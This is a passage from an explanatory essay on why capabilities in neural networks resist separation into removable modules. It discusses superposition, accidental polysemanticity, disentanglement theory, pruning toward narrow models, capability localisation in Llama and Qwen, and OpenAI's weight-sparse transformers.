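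It is also uncertain how much superposition explains in large models. Elhage and colleagues call it "very unclear" what to generalise from their toy networks. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) offers indirect evidence. If a network packs many features into $m$ dimensions in roughly random directions, their average squared overlap is $1/m$, which suggests that loss should fall in proportion to $1/m$ as networks widen. Shi and colleagues report a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 for open-weight language models, close to the predicted 1, but caution that a matching exponent doesn't identify the mechanism. In the paper's toy models, changing the weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also changed the amount of superposition, so sharing depends partly on training settings even when the number of features and dimensions is fixed.

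### The loss does not depend on layout

Features can also end up mixed when a network has enough units to give each feature its own, because the loss depends only on the network's outputs. Elhage and colleagues make this argument for activations that no activation function acts on directly, such as word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words inside a language model. If the activations are multiplied by any invertible matrix $M$, and the weights applied to them are multiplied by $M^{-1}$, the outputs stay exactly the same, and so does the loss. If the original network kept each feature on its own unit, nearly all of these equivalent networks spread each feature over many units.

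Few of the possible arrangements of features line up with the axes. If two features are at right angles in a plane, a random rotation puts them within five degrees of the axes about one time in nine. In hundreds of dimensions, the chance is negligible.

Weight decay doesn't prevent entanglement, because it penalises the sum of the squared weights, which a rotation leaves unchanged. It can even encourage spreading a signal across units. If two units already carry the same signal, reading it from one with a weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, while reading it from both with weights of ½ adds only ¼ + ¼ = ½.

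An activation function breaks the symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. Features then tend to line up with units to some extent, but how strongly depends on the function, which may be why the softplus and tanh networks differed.

Ordinary training doesn't penalize connections just because they link unrelated tasks. The weights start out random, so every unit in a dense layer begins with a connection to every unit in the next. Gradient descent weakens a connection only if doing so lowers the loss. A connection between two unrelated tasks can therefore persist if later weights cancel its effect, or if the effect is too small to matter.

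### Sharing by accident

One unit can also come to represent two features because of the random starting weights. Lecomte and colleagues call this incidental polysemanticity in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024). A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated features. A preliminary report on the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the mechanism with a network like that of Elhage and colleagues, except that it has more units than features, receives one feature at a time, and is trained with a penalty proportional to the size of its activations.

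Two forces act on each weight that links a feature to a unit. The reconstruction error pushes the weight up in proportion to its current size, and the penalty pushes it down by a fixed amount. Ignoring constant factors, a weight grows if its size exceeds

$$\frac{\lambda}{1 - \lVert w_i \rVert^2},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty and $w_i$ is the list of weights for feature $i$. Smaller weights shrink. As $\lVert w_i \rVert$ approaches 1, the threshold rises and eliminates more weights, until only one unit represents the feature. This is usually the unit that had the largest weight for the feature at the start.

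With $m$ units, two features have the same likely winner with probability $1/m$. If their weights to that unit have the same sign, the features interfere, and at least one of them loses the unit. If the signs are opposite, the ReLU at the output removes the interference and both features stay. For $n$ features, the expected number of permanent collisions is

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{2m} \approx \frac{n^2}{4m}.$$

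A network with 100 features and 1,000 units would have about 2.5 such collisions, even though it has ten units per feature. Widening alone would make collisions unlikely only if the number of units grew roughly with the square of the number of features. Experiments in *Incidental polysemanticity* followed the predicted trend.

The setting is unusually favourable to accidental sharing because two features never occur together, so sharing does no harm. A commenter on the report predicted that the effect would shrink considerably, perhaps to zero, if features could occur together. The authors replied that most unrelated features rarely do, but agreed that the difference this makes needed measuring. The activation penalty is also uncommon in ordinary training, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the units can have a similar effect.

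When two features share a unit by accident, the sharing should be easy to undo, since the network has room for both. The report suggests duplicating the unit, halving the outgoing weights of each copy, adding a little noise and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature. This is only a proposal, and it wouldn't work for superposition in a network with no spare units.

### What unlabelled data cannot settle

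Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that an unsupervised method cannot, in general, recover the independent causes of its data by looking for independent components. In their setting, a random process draws independent factors $z_1, \dots, z_d$, such as an object's position and colour, and a generator turns them into an observation $x$, such as an image. A representation is disentangled if a change in one factor changes only one number in the representation. An unsupervised method receives only the observations, without labels for the factors.

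The theorem says that for two or more independent factors with a probability density, there are infinitely many invertible functions $f$ such that $\hat z = f(z)$ has exactly the same distribution as $z$, yet almost everywhere each component of $\hat z$ depends on every component of $z$:

$$\frac{\partial f_i}{\partial z_j} \neq 0 \quad \text{for all } i \text{ and } j.$$

The simplest case has two independent factors that follow the standard bell curve. Let

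$$\hat z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad \hat z_2 = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt2}.$$

Each component of $\hat z$ has variance ½ + ½ = 1, and their covariance is ½ − ½ = 0, so they are again independent and follow bell curves. A generator that takes $\hat z$ as input, undoes the mixing and then draws the image would produce the same images with the same probabilities, so no one can tell from the images alone which pair is the real one. This also works for other distributions if one converts each factor to a bell curve by matching percentiles, mixes the results and converts them back.

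The theorem covers arbitrary data-generating processes, but Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias can exploit, so disentanglement may still be possible in practice. The theorem also doesn't apply when the data is labeled, as when developers tell a network which documents are about virology. Because it concerns what the numbers in a representation stand for, it doesn't determine whether the network's parameters divide into removable parts.

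The theorem also doesn't imply that separation reduces performance. Separation is hard to induce in this case, but the separated and mixed generators fit the data equally well, so enforcing separation doesn't worsen the fit. The separated generator may still be harder for a particular network to compute.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 variational autoencoders on seven sets of simple images, using six methods, six penalty strengths and 50 random starts. These models encode an image as a small set of random numbers and reconstruct the image from them. The random start and the penalty strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the team found no way to identify well-separated models without labels. For most methods, stronger penalties made the random numbers less correlated, as intended, but made their averages, which researchers normally use as the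 representation, more correlated.

They also found no evidence that separated representations let a later model learn from fewer examples. A longer version of the study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), says only that separation doesn't necessarily have this benefit.

### When modules specialise

Building modules into a network doesn't guarantee that they specialise. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein et al., 2023) analyses when they do, using data with a known division. In one example, an agent has to reach one of eight objects that differ in size, shape and colour. The network receives these three properties as inputs of +1 or −1, plus one identifier input per object that is on only for that object. It has to output a series of left and right turns, which depend only on the properties, and a separate memorised behaviour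 for each object.

The network could get the turns right by using the properties, memorising the turns for each identifier, or combining the two, and all of these fit the training data perfectly. The rule based on properties is much easier to learn from few examples. Three different objects chosen at random are enough to determine it 57% of the time and four are enough 91% of the time, while memorising takes all eight.

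Jarvis and colleagues solved the training equations exactly for linear networks, which have no activation functions. For every dataset of this kind, networks without modules failed to learn the pure rule. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a turn depends on one property, the network puts weight $a$ on that property, and the identifiers supply the remaining $1 - a$. Gradient descent from very small starting weights finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is

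$$a^2 + 8(1-a)^2.$$

The minimum is at $a = 8/9$, so the network takes a ninth of the answer from the identifiers, although it doesn't need them. This ninth doesn't carry over to a new object.

Modular networks learned the pure rule only when their modules exactly matched the division in the data. In the calculation above, a separate module for the turns would change nothing if it still received the identifiers, so a developer would have to know in advance which inputs to withhold. Jarvis and colleagues report that their findings also held for a convolutional network that labelled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999.

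Unlike superposition, this kind of mixing doesn't help the network. The mixed and separated solutions have the same training loss, but the separated one generalises better. Enforcing a division here would improve performance if it were the right division, but otherwise the mixing would remain.

### Fractured entangled representations

Kumar and colleagues propose that such needless mixing is widespread. Under their "fractured entangled representation" hypothesis, networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to end up like the jumbled skull network, with single concepts fractured into disconnected mechanisms and independent behaviours entangled. Csordás and colleagues' networks that learned addition twice would be an example of fracture.

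Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is the skull pictures. Besides comparing the units, they varied one weight at a time and watched how each picture changed. In the Picbreeder network, some single weights controlled recognisable properties, such as how wide the mouth opened, and most changes preserved the skull's symmetry. In the network trained by gradient descent, changing a weight usually distorted the skull and broke the symmetry. These experiments test the parameters directly, which pictures of unit activity can't do. They also illustrate a more general point made in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025), that two representations can agree on all the observed data and still behave differently when somebody intervenes on them.

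Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning matters. Among the ancestors of the Picbreeder skull, symmetry appeared well before anything resembling a skull, and later versions inherited it. The network trained by gradient descent had the finished picture as its target from the start and apparently learned the two sides separately. An older experiment by Woolley and Stanley suggests that the fixed target may contribute more to the entanglement than gradient descent does. They used Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm to reproduce particular pictures without people guiding the search, and the resulting networks had many more units and connections than the originals.

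The evidence from language models is weaker. In all three trials of each question, GPT-3 correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. Kumar and colleagues take this as a sign of separate counting mechanisms, but a wrong answer can have many causes, and three trials of two questions is a very small test. GPT-4 answers both correctly, which Kumar and colleagues acknowledge could mean either that the mechanisms merged or that the fracture remains and the model covers more cases. Questions like these can't test the hypothesis if a right answer is also compatible with fracture.

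The trained skull network might look orderly if its activity were viewed along different directions. Kumar and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which rotates the axes towards the directions of greatest variation, and still saw disorder. But a rotation may not reveal all the order there is, since Saha and colleagues found that a general linear map could separate motion from colour when a rotation couldn't. Stronger evidence comes from changing many weights at once in random directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of axes. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways under this test, while the trained one did not.

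Gradual growth, human selection and the lack of a fixed target all set the Picbreeder network apart, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the difference. Training on a single picture also does little to push a network toward a general rule about skulls. Kumar and colleagues suggest training a network on many skulls to see whether it eventually learns one rule for symmetry that covers them all or accumulates more special cases.

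### An argument that training should favour decomposition

A forum post, *Neural Network have a bias towards Highly Decomposable Functions*, argues that networks have a built-in preference for functions that break into simple pieces. A network with $l$ layers computes a composition of $l$ functions. If $N_i(f_i)$ is the number of parameter settings for which layer $i$ computes $f_i$, the number of settings for which the whole network computes $f$ is

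$$N(f) = \sum_{f_1 \circ \cdots \circ f_l = f} N_1(f_1)\cdots N_l(f_l).$$

The sum runs over every way of composing $f$ from one function per layer. A function with many such decompositions tends to have more parameter settings that produce it, so randomly chosen parameters are more likely to yield it. If training behaves somewhat like choosing at random among the settings that fit the data, it should favour such functions too.

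"Decomposable" here means that a function breaks into successive steps, which doesn't require separate modules. For example, suppose each layer turns one bit into another in one of four ways: keep the bit, flip it, always return 0 or always return 1. Two layers have 16 combinations. Six of them always return 0, while only two return the original bit (keep twice or flip twice). A function that ignores its input can therefore be built in more ways than one that preserves it, and although it is simple, it has no meaningful modules.

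The argument could also be applied to modules. If one module has $a$ equivalent settings and another has $b$, together they have $a \times b$, because each can change without disturbing the other. But a modular arrangement also needs the connections between its parts to be close to zero. The split layer described earlier has 5,000 missing cross-connections. If "close to zero" means within the central hundredth of a weight's range, only one setting in $10^{10{,}000}$ has all 5,000 close to zero. Entangled arrangements are constrained too, since their cross-connections must cancel out or do something useful, so counting settings could favour either kind.

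The post includes no experiment, and the available evidence suggests any tendency for training to produce modules is weak. For instance, Filan and colleagues' plain networks trained on digits were barely more clustered than copies with shuffled weights.

### Do evolutionary explanations carry over?

Evolution also works by trial and improvement, yet it has produced bodies with distinct organs. One explanation is that connections such as nerve fibres take up space and energy, and longer ones take more. If an organism can support only a limited number of connections, the ones it keeps will mostly link parts that work on the same problem. This probably doesn't fully explain modularity even in biology, since in some modular systems, such as signalling inside bacteria, connections don't obviously take up space or energy.

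An ordinary dense layer has no comparable penalty on connections. Connecting two distant units takes the same computation as connecting two neighbours, and the layer performs the multiplication whether or not the connection is useful. The explanation is therefore consistent with the difference in modularity between organisms and trained networks. If it is right, adding a connection penalty to the loss, as some regularisers do, might make networks more modular.

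Cells also have physical conflicts that units in a neural network don't have. A cell can't keep its potassium level steady for one chemical process while letting it rise and fall to send electrical signals. A unit also has only one value at a time, but that value can mean one thing in a virology paper and another in a Lisp program.

Another explanation is that the environment changes piece by piece. In simulations published in 2005, Kashtan and Alon evolved networks to compute logical functions and periodically changed only part of the function. They reported that the networks became modular, with parts that corresponded to the parts of the function. A modular network can adapt to such a change by altering one part, while an entangled one may have to relearn everything. At least one later team failed to replicate the result, but it called its conclusion tentative and said that the original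 paper's conventions were hard to reconstruct.

This mechanism may not work under gradient descent. In ordinary training, the goal stays the same and each batch contains a mixture of tasks, so the network never has to readapt. Even alternating the goals might not be enough. In an evolving population, lineages that adapt quickly after each change leave more descendants, so selection can favour adaptability over many generations. Gradient descent normally updates a single network to reduce its current loss, which doesn't measure how easily the network could learn the next goal. To reproduce the evolutionary pressure, a developer would have to add that to the loss, for example by scoring the network a few training steps after each change.

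A piecemeal change is also hard to define for a large network. One natural definition is that networks for the old and new goals can be identical except in one part. But if a tenth of the parameters is enough to achieve either goal, each solution can go in that tenth while the other nine tenths stay the same. Any two such goals would then qualify, even if they had nothing in common, so the definition would be of little use for predicting which changes produce modules.

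## Which capabilities resist separation, and why?

Some capabilities may resist separation because a network can't learn or run one without another. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) considers how a developer could make a model that is good at one thing and can't do the rest. The developer can train a small model on that one thing alone or cut down a general model. Both methods are difficult, for different reasons.

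### A skill that needs other skills

Michaud and colleagues built a task based on parity, which is whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. The input is a string of bits, a few of which are control bits that determine which subtasks are on. Each subtask has its own small set of the remaining bits. The answer is the parity of all the bits belonging to the subtasks that are on, with 1 for odd and 0 for even. The network has to learn from examples which bits belong to which subtask.

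Suppose subtask A computes the parity of three bits that read 1, 0, 1, and subtask B computes the parity of three others that read 1, 1, 1. A's answer is 0 (two ones) and B's is 1 (three ones). When both subtasks are active, the six bits contain five ones, so the answer is 1, which is also the parity of the two separate answers. A network that has learned A and B therefore has little left to learn for the combined task.

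Without A and B, the six-bit problem is hard because a network that has found five of the six bits still does no better than chance, since the missing bit flips the answer half the time. A learner that tested sets of bits one by one would have to search 906,192 subsets to find which 6 of 32 bits matter. If it learned two 3-bit parts first, it would search 4,960 subsets for each, or 9,920 in all, about 91 times fewer. Gradient descent doesn't search this way, but it also gets no partial credit for finding only some of the bits.

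The actual experiment was harder than the illustration. Michaud and colleagues used 64 task bits and four subtasks of four bits each, so the composite task depended on 16 bits. In the illustration's terms, learning the composite directly would mean searching about 490 trillion subsets, while learning the subtasks first would mean four searches of 635,376 subsets each. They trained 40 networks, each with two hidden layers of 128 units, on equal amounts of the four subtasks and the composite, and 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, usually within 200 million. They trained another 40 on the composite alone. These networks had at least as much practice on the composite, but none learned it within 2 billion examples.

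Networks with a single hidden layer learned the composite more slowly, and only 19 of 40 learned it. Widening that layer until the network had as many parameters as the two-layer version didn't help (16 of 40 learned it). This fits the natural explanation that the first layer computes the small parities and the second combines them. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because even single-layer networks trained on the broad data did better than two-layer networks trained on the composite alone.

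A developer who leaves out the simple subtasks to keep a model narrow may get a model that can't do the narrow task either. Michaud and colleagues call the task "fairly contrived" and don't know how common such strong effects are in practice. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a broad body of text.

### Skills without a location

The other route starts with a network that already has all the skills. Michaud and colleagues trained networks on two families of subtasks. Each family had three subtasks of three bits and their composite, and the families had no task bits in common. They then tried to keep the first composite and delete the second by pruning. Each hidden unit $g$ got a score,

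$$s_g = \big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta) - L(\theta_g^*)\big]\,\big|,$$

where $L(\theta)$ is the loss on the first composite and $L(\theta_g^*)$ is the loss after removing that unit. They removed the units with the lowest scores first.

Accuracy on the first composite dropped quickly, but 1,000 steps of extra training could often restore it. That is too few steps to learn the composite from scratch, so some of the mechanism must have survived. But the second composite often survived too. Retraining could often recover part of it even after the removal of as many units as the first could lose and still recover to 98% accuracy. Some units had high scores for subtasks in both families.

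How entangled the two composites were depended heavily on the random initialization. In some networks, pruning for one permanently removed the other. The task was the same in every run, so it can't require this entanglement, which looks more like the accidental sharing that Lecomte and colleagues described.

Michaud and colleagues could get rid of it with a penalty called the group lasso, which they added to the loss during further training:

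$$R(\theta) = \sum_{g} \sqrt{\sum_{i \in g} \theta_i^2}.$$

Each group $g$ contains all the weights into and out of one unit. Suppose two units each have weights 3 and 4. Ordinary weight decay gives a penalty of 25 + 25 = 50. The penalty is still 18 + 32 = 50 if one unit has weights of about 4.24 and 5.66 and the other has only zeros. The group lasso penalty, however, falls from 5 + 5 = 10 to about 7.07, so it pushes training towards setting all of a unit's weights to zero, and an engineer can then delete that unit.

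After 10,000 steps with this penalty, the networks needed fewer units for the first composite, and Michaud and colleagues could not recover the second at any level of pruning. However, these steps used data for the first composite only, so nothing in the loss protected the second. The experiment shows that a penalty can make a network narrow, but not that one network can keep both skills in separate parts, which a developer would need for a module that can be switched on and off.

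### Cutting down a general model

Michaud and colleagues also compared three ways of producing a small specialist network, which had to recognise even handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. The first was to train it from scratch. The second was distillation, in which a small network learns to copy the full output probabilities of a larger one. The third was to prune a general network with two layers of 1,200 units. For a given number of units, pruning needed less data than the other two methods, and only pruning consistently reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden units. Pruning heavily in one step and then repairing the damage with further training often worked best.

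The language-model version used Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, with Python code as the narrow domain. When Michaud and colleagues removed units from its MLP blocks without preparing the model first, the loss rose quickly. Training with the group lasso beforehand made the loss rise more slowly during pruning but increased it slightly, and pruning immediately and retraining afterwards seemed more efficient overall. Pruned models reached a given loss on Python with much less data than models of the same size that were trained from scratch or distilled from the larger Llama-3.1-8B. This comparison doesn't count the resources used to train Llama-3.2-1B, so it is relevant to someone who already has a general model. Michaud and colleagues also call it tentative because they didn't tune the settings for each model size.

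Surprisingly, the choice of parts to remove hardly mattered after retraining. Pruning random parts did more damage at first than pruning the parts that seemed least important for Python, but retraining closed the gap, which suggests that there was no distinct set of "Python" units to protect. One comparison removed half the MLP units and a fifth of the dimensions that carry information between layers. After 5,365 steps of retraining, the carefully pruned model was back at the original loss of about 1.3, and the randomly pruned one was at 1.301.

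This evidence is weaker than it looks. Michaud and colleagues estimated importance from gradients. Their estimates correlated well with the true effect of removal for MLP units (0.80 on a log scale), but the correlation was only 0.05 for the dimensions between layers, so pruning those dimensions by estimated importance was close to pruning them at random. Thousands of retraining steps can also rebuild a skill instead of uncovering it. Nobody tested the pruned models on anything except Python, so we don't know whether they had lost their other skills.

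Other researchers have found that a skill can depend on a very small part of a model. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units of an attention layer. They switched off random sets of heads and measured accuracy each time. They then estimated how much each head mattered, using a regression that tends to set most of the estimates to zero. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, switching off the top five for mathematics lowered accuracy by 41 points on school word problems and by 1 point on a set of general tests.

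But a skill can depend on a part of the model without being located there. Two of the five heads accounted for most of the damage, and earlier work had found that one attends to the first number in a sum and the other to the second. Without them, the model can't retrieve the numbers, even if it adds them elsewhere. When Bair and colleagues instead kept only the task's own heads, the model performed poorly. The heads are necessary for arithmetic but not sufficient, so an engineer couldn't extract them as an arithmetic module.

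### Four reasons for resistance

The experiments so far suggest four reasons why two capabilities might be hard to separate. These reasons need different remedies, and adding parameters helps with only some of the four.

One reason capabilities resist separation is that they share prerequisites. The composite parity task needs the small parities, just as virology needs general biology. The evidence for this is that removing the prerequisite ruins the advanced skill, while removing the advanced skill spares the prerequisite. Training on the prerequisite should also speed up learning of the advanced skill, as it did for parity. Bair and colleagues found something similar in the first two layers of their models, where a few heads mattered to almost everything. Switching off one of them in Llama-3.1-8B lowered its scores by 81 points in mathematics, 63 in code and 38 on the general tests. They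 set these "universal" heads aside before measuring how specific the others were, so their results show that some heads are specialised, not that whole skills are.

More parameters can help here only by letting each module hold its own copy of the prerequisite, as with the plural-noun detector in the split layer. An advanced skill still stops working if every copy of its prerequisite is deleted, however many parameters the model has.

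Two capabilities may also share parameters only because superposition saves space, even if they have nothing in common. The telltale sign would be that separation gets easier to enforce as the network gets wider, with the data and final loss held constant. Adding parameters should help more directly here than with the other three reasons. If the sharing also changes from one random initialization to the next, as in the parity networks, some of it is accidental and the network may already have enough room.

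Bair and colleagues report that larger models localise their skills more, which would support this explanation, but their figures are mixed. Switching off the top five mathematics heads lowered accuracy by 23, 41 and 41 points in Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, and by 32, 61 and 23 points in Qwen models with 3, 7 and 14 billion. On code, the smallest Qwen model lost the most. The Llama losses may have grown with size partly because the larger models scored higher to begin with and so had more accuracy to lose. None of these models was a wider copy of another trained on the same data to the same loss, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of room.

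A third possibility is that a network solves many tasks with one distributed algorithm. Every part might contribute a little to the same general procedure, leaving no smaller part to extract for a single task. Michaud and colleagues raise this possibility at the end of their paper. If a general model is a large collection of task-specific circuits, it should be possible to transfer the relevant ones into a strong specialist. If its intelligence comes from "a single unified algorithm", a specialist may not be able to match the general model.

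To show that an algorithm is distributed, an engineer would have to find that the damage from removing part of the network depends on how much is removed and hardly on which part. The random pruning result fits this pattern. The pattern would also have to hold for rotated and stretched directions, not just single units, because Saha and colleagues separated motion from colour in networks where no unit did only one job. It would have to hold at every width and for every random start. More parameters wouldn't make such an algorithm easier to separate unless they led training to a different one.

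Finally, the data may have no clear boundary. Predicting a single sentence at the end of a detective novel can take logic, a grasp of motives and some idea of how bullets travel, and no label on the document could send each of these to its own module. When this is the problem, careful labellers disagree, and the measured cost of separation changes when someone moves the boundary. Adding parameters doesn't help. Labelling smaller pieces of text may help when the capability shows in particular words, as knowledge of virology often does, but less when it is a way of thinking.

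Several of these reasons can apply at once, and they can't be identified from a low compute ratio alone. An experimenter could widen the network, give both modules the data for the suspected prerequisite, or redraw the labels, making one change at a time to see which raises the ratio.

### Facts and memorised text against logic

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) makes the most direct comparison between kinds of capability. It sorts the contents of a model's weights by how widely the model uses them, using the curvature of the loss as the measure. A direction in the weights has high curvature if a small change along it sharply raises the average loss, which suggests that many inputs probably rely on it. If the average loss hardly changes, probably few inputs do.

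For a weight matrix $W$, they collected the activations going in and the gradients coming back over about 20 million tokens. From these they computed the main directions $v_j$ of the activations, with strengths $\mu_j$, and the main directions $u_i$ of the gradients, with strengths $\lambda_i$. The matrix is then a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j,$$

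and the product $\lambda_i \mu_j$ estimates the curvature for each piece. They kept the pieces with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and deleted the rest. In OLMo-2 7B, an open model whose training data is public, they did this to two of the three MLP weight matrices in each of three late layers. This was the accuracy that remained:

| Kind of task | Share of original accuracy kept |
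|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

The edit harmed arithmetic more than logic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model reasoned exactly as before and reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave 220 instead of 260. Factual accuracy barely fell for the most common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for which person runs which company. Rare facts and exact sums therefore seem to depend on weights that little else uses, while logic seems to depend on weights that many tasks share.

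If that is right, the shared weights that let logic survive the edit also make it hard to delete, because removing them would damage much else. Merullo and colleagues didn't try the reverse edit, so this remains an inference. The percentages also overstate how much ability survives on tasks where guessing works. A model that falls from 80% to chance on true-or-false questions keeps 62% of its accuracy, but one that can no longer add may keep none. Even where benchmark scores held up, the edit made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity (the exponential of the loss) from 19.0 to 22.8.

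Results for factual domains differ from those for single facts. Bair and colleagues looked for heads specific to hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the two smaller Llama models, switching off one head reduced scores on all three subjects to about chance, but it did the same to scores on a general-knowledge exam. The head seems to serve multiple-choice questions about knowledge rather than any of the subjects, so tests of whether a model has lost a subject should use more than one question format. In Llama-3.1-8B, they found no such head, the subjects overlapped, and no method lowered scores by much.

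### Languages, reasoning and other people

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, make the strongest claim that broad abilities separate without anything enforcing the separation. They tested six finished models of 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. For each task they wrote pairs of questions that differ in one detail and have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They scored each unit by multiplying the difference in its activation between the two questions by the gradient of the model's preference for the right answer. They then took the top 0.1% of units for one task, replaced their activations with those from the altered question, and measured accuracy on every other task.

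| Units important for | Points lost on other tasks of that kind | Points lost on other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language (grammar and word meaning) | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The pattern held in all six models, and Han and colleagues compare it to the specialised networks of the human brain. The pattern is much clearer than what Hod and colleagues found in image classifiers, though the tasks in Han and colleagues' study also differed much more from one another.

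The method can't detect everything the tasks share, however. A unit that behaves the same way for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16 scores zero, even if the model needs it. That excludes units used to read the question and identify the kind of problem, which is where one would expect shared prerequisites. Even the high-scoring units for different kinds of task overlapped by 3%, whereas two random sets of that size would overlap by 0.1% or less. The result shows that large models have some specialised units for each kind of task, but not that the rest of the model could do without them after further training, or that training could confine the whole ability to those units.

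Languages look comparatively easy to separate. *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization* (2026) compares Qwen models before and after specialised training in mathematics or code, and identifies the 1% of channels whose activity changed most. For the same subject, these channels differed strongly between languages. Results from *Skill Issue* (2026) partly fit this. Three models played simple strategy games in several languages, and the same model could play noticeably better in one language than in another, with English the best on average and Hebrew among the worst. However, the size of the gap varied a lot between models, and the weaker play could also come from misreading the rules. If a model does hold part of a skill separately for each language, deleting a language should be easier, but deleting the skill should be harder because it would have to be found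 in every language.

There is less evidence on modelling other people. Social reasoning had the smallest effect in Han and colleagues' table, which could mean that it is spread over more units or that the model has other ways to reach the answer. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) identifies a very sparse set of parameters to which theory of mind (the ability to infer what others believe and want) is sensitive, but changing them also impaired the model's understanding of language. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) used ablation to compare theory of mind with understanding what a speaker implies, and acknowledges that the two probably share general abilities as well as social ones. These results are compatible with a shared prerequisite, but they don't rule out a problem with the tests.

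Even which skills count as "reasoning" is uncertain. Han and colleagues group logic with arithmetic and code because they think one brain network supports all three. *Logical subspace in LLMs* (2026) cites newer evidence that abstract formal reasoning has a separate brain network from that one. Merullo and colleagues' edit damaged arithmetic but spared logic, which is another reason to doubt that the two belong in one module.

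Researchers have trained models from which a language or a body of biology knowledge can be removed, so they can measure how much separating these harms the model. No experiment appears to have confined general reasoning, physical reasoning, or the modelling of other people to a removable part from the start of training and measured what the rest of the model lost.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (AlKhamissi, De Sabbata et al., 2025) divided the layers of an already trained language model into four expert modules, including ones for language, logic and social reasoning, and trained it further so that each would specialise. Switching off a module substantially reduced performance. The researchers also applied tests that neuroscientists use to locate functions in the brain. The tests for language and logic identified the intended modules, but the test for theory of mind didn't identify the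 social one. They attribute this to the small size of that test, and they may be right. However, the original training had already mixed these abilities before the model was divided, so the experiment can't show what it would cost to keep them apart from the start.

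## What does it cost to make a language model's weights sparse?

To make a language model's weights sparse, developers limit the number of connections in the network during training, in the hope that each task will use only a few of them. Nobody has to label which documents concern virology or decide which units should handle them. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published the main test of this idea in November 2025. Their sparse language models contain small circuits that a person can trace, but the models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of similar ability.

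### Training with almost no connections

The models are transformers built much like GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They are trained only on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models. Each training step updates every weight in the ordinary way, then sets all but the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights.

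A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again later in training. Suppose only two of a matrix's four weights can be nonzero, and the weights are 0.9, −0.5, 0 and 0. The next update changes them to 0.9, −0.4, 0.45 and 0.1. The program keeps the two largest in magnitude, 0.9 and 0.45, so the third connection replaces the second. Training this way takes more computation because it needs a gradient for every possible connection, including those whose weights are zero.

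During training, the permitted number of nonzero weights falls linearly from fully dense to its target, which is about one in 1,000 at the sparsest. This usually takes the first half of the run, but it takes the first 80% for the largest and sparsest models. To reduce the number of dead neurons, the program keeps at least four nonzero weights in each neuron, although this makes the loss worse. One component, a table that predicts each token from the one before it, stays dense so that the sparse weights don't have to store common pairs.

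Gao and colleagues also allowed only about one in four units to be active at a time. They found that adding some activation sparsity to weight sparsity improves the trade-off between ability and interpretability, but adding too much worsens it.

Activation sparsity has a longer history as a way to make networks readable. In 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues proposed softmax linear units, which multiply each unit's input by its share of an exponential total across the layer:

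$$h_i = x_i \cdot \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_j e^{x_j}}.$$

For two units with inputs 4 and 1, the outputs are about 3.81 and 0.05, so the stronger unit almost completely suppresses the weaker one. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) report in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* that this suppression made more neurons respond to a single recognisable concept without harming the model's predictions. But the weights stayed dense, so a neuron with a clear meaning could still connect to every unit in the next layer.

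### From a model to a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 small tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. For example, it decides whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, or whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task, they searched for the smallest part of the network that could do it. The parts they could remove, called nodes, are single neurons, single attention channels, and the points where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, the list of numbers that carries information from one layer to the next. An edge is a nonzero weight that joins two nodes. Each node gets an on-off switch, and a separate training run adjusts only the switches to minimise

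$$\text{task loss} + c \times (\text{number of nodes kept}).$$

An on-off switch has no slope, so the program uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. It holds any node that is off at its average activation over the training data. The search ends with the number of nodes that gives a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer ($e^{-0.15} \approx 0.86$). Gao and colleagues ran this procedure 256 times for each model and task to tune its settings. Their main measure of interpretability is the number of edges in the final circuit, averaged over the tasks.

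### Nine connections that close a string

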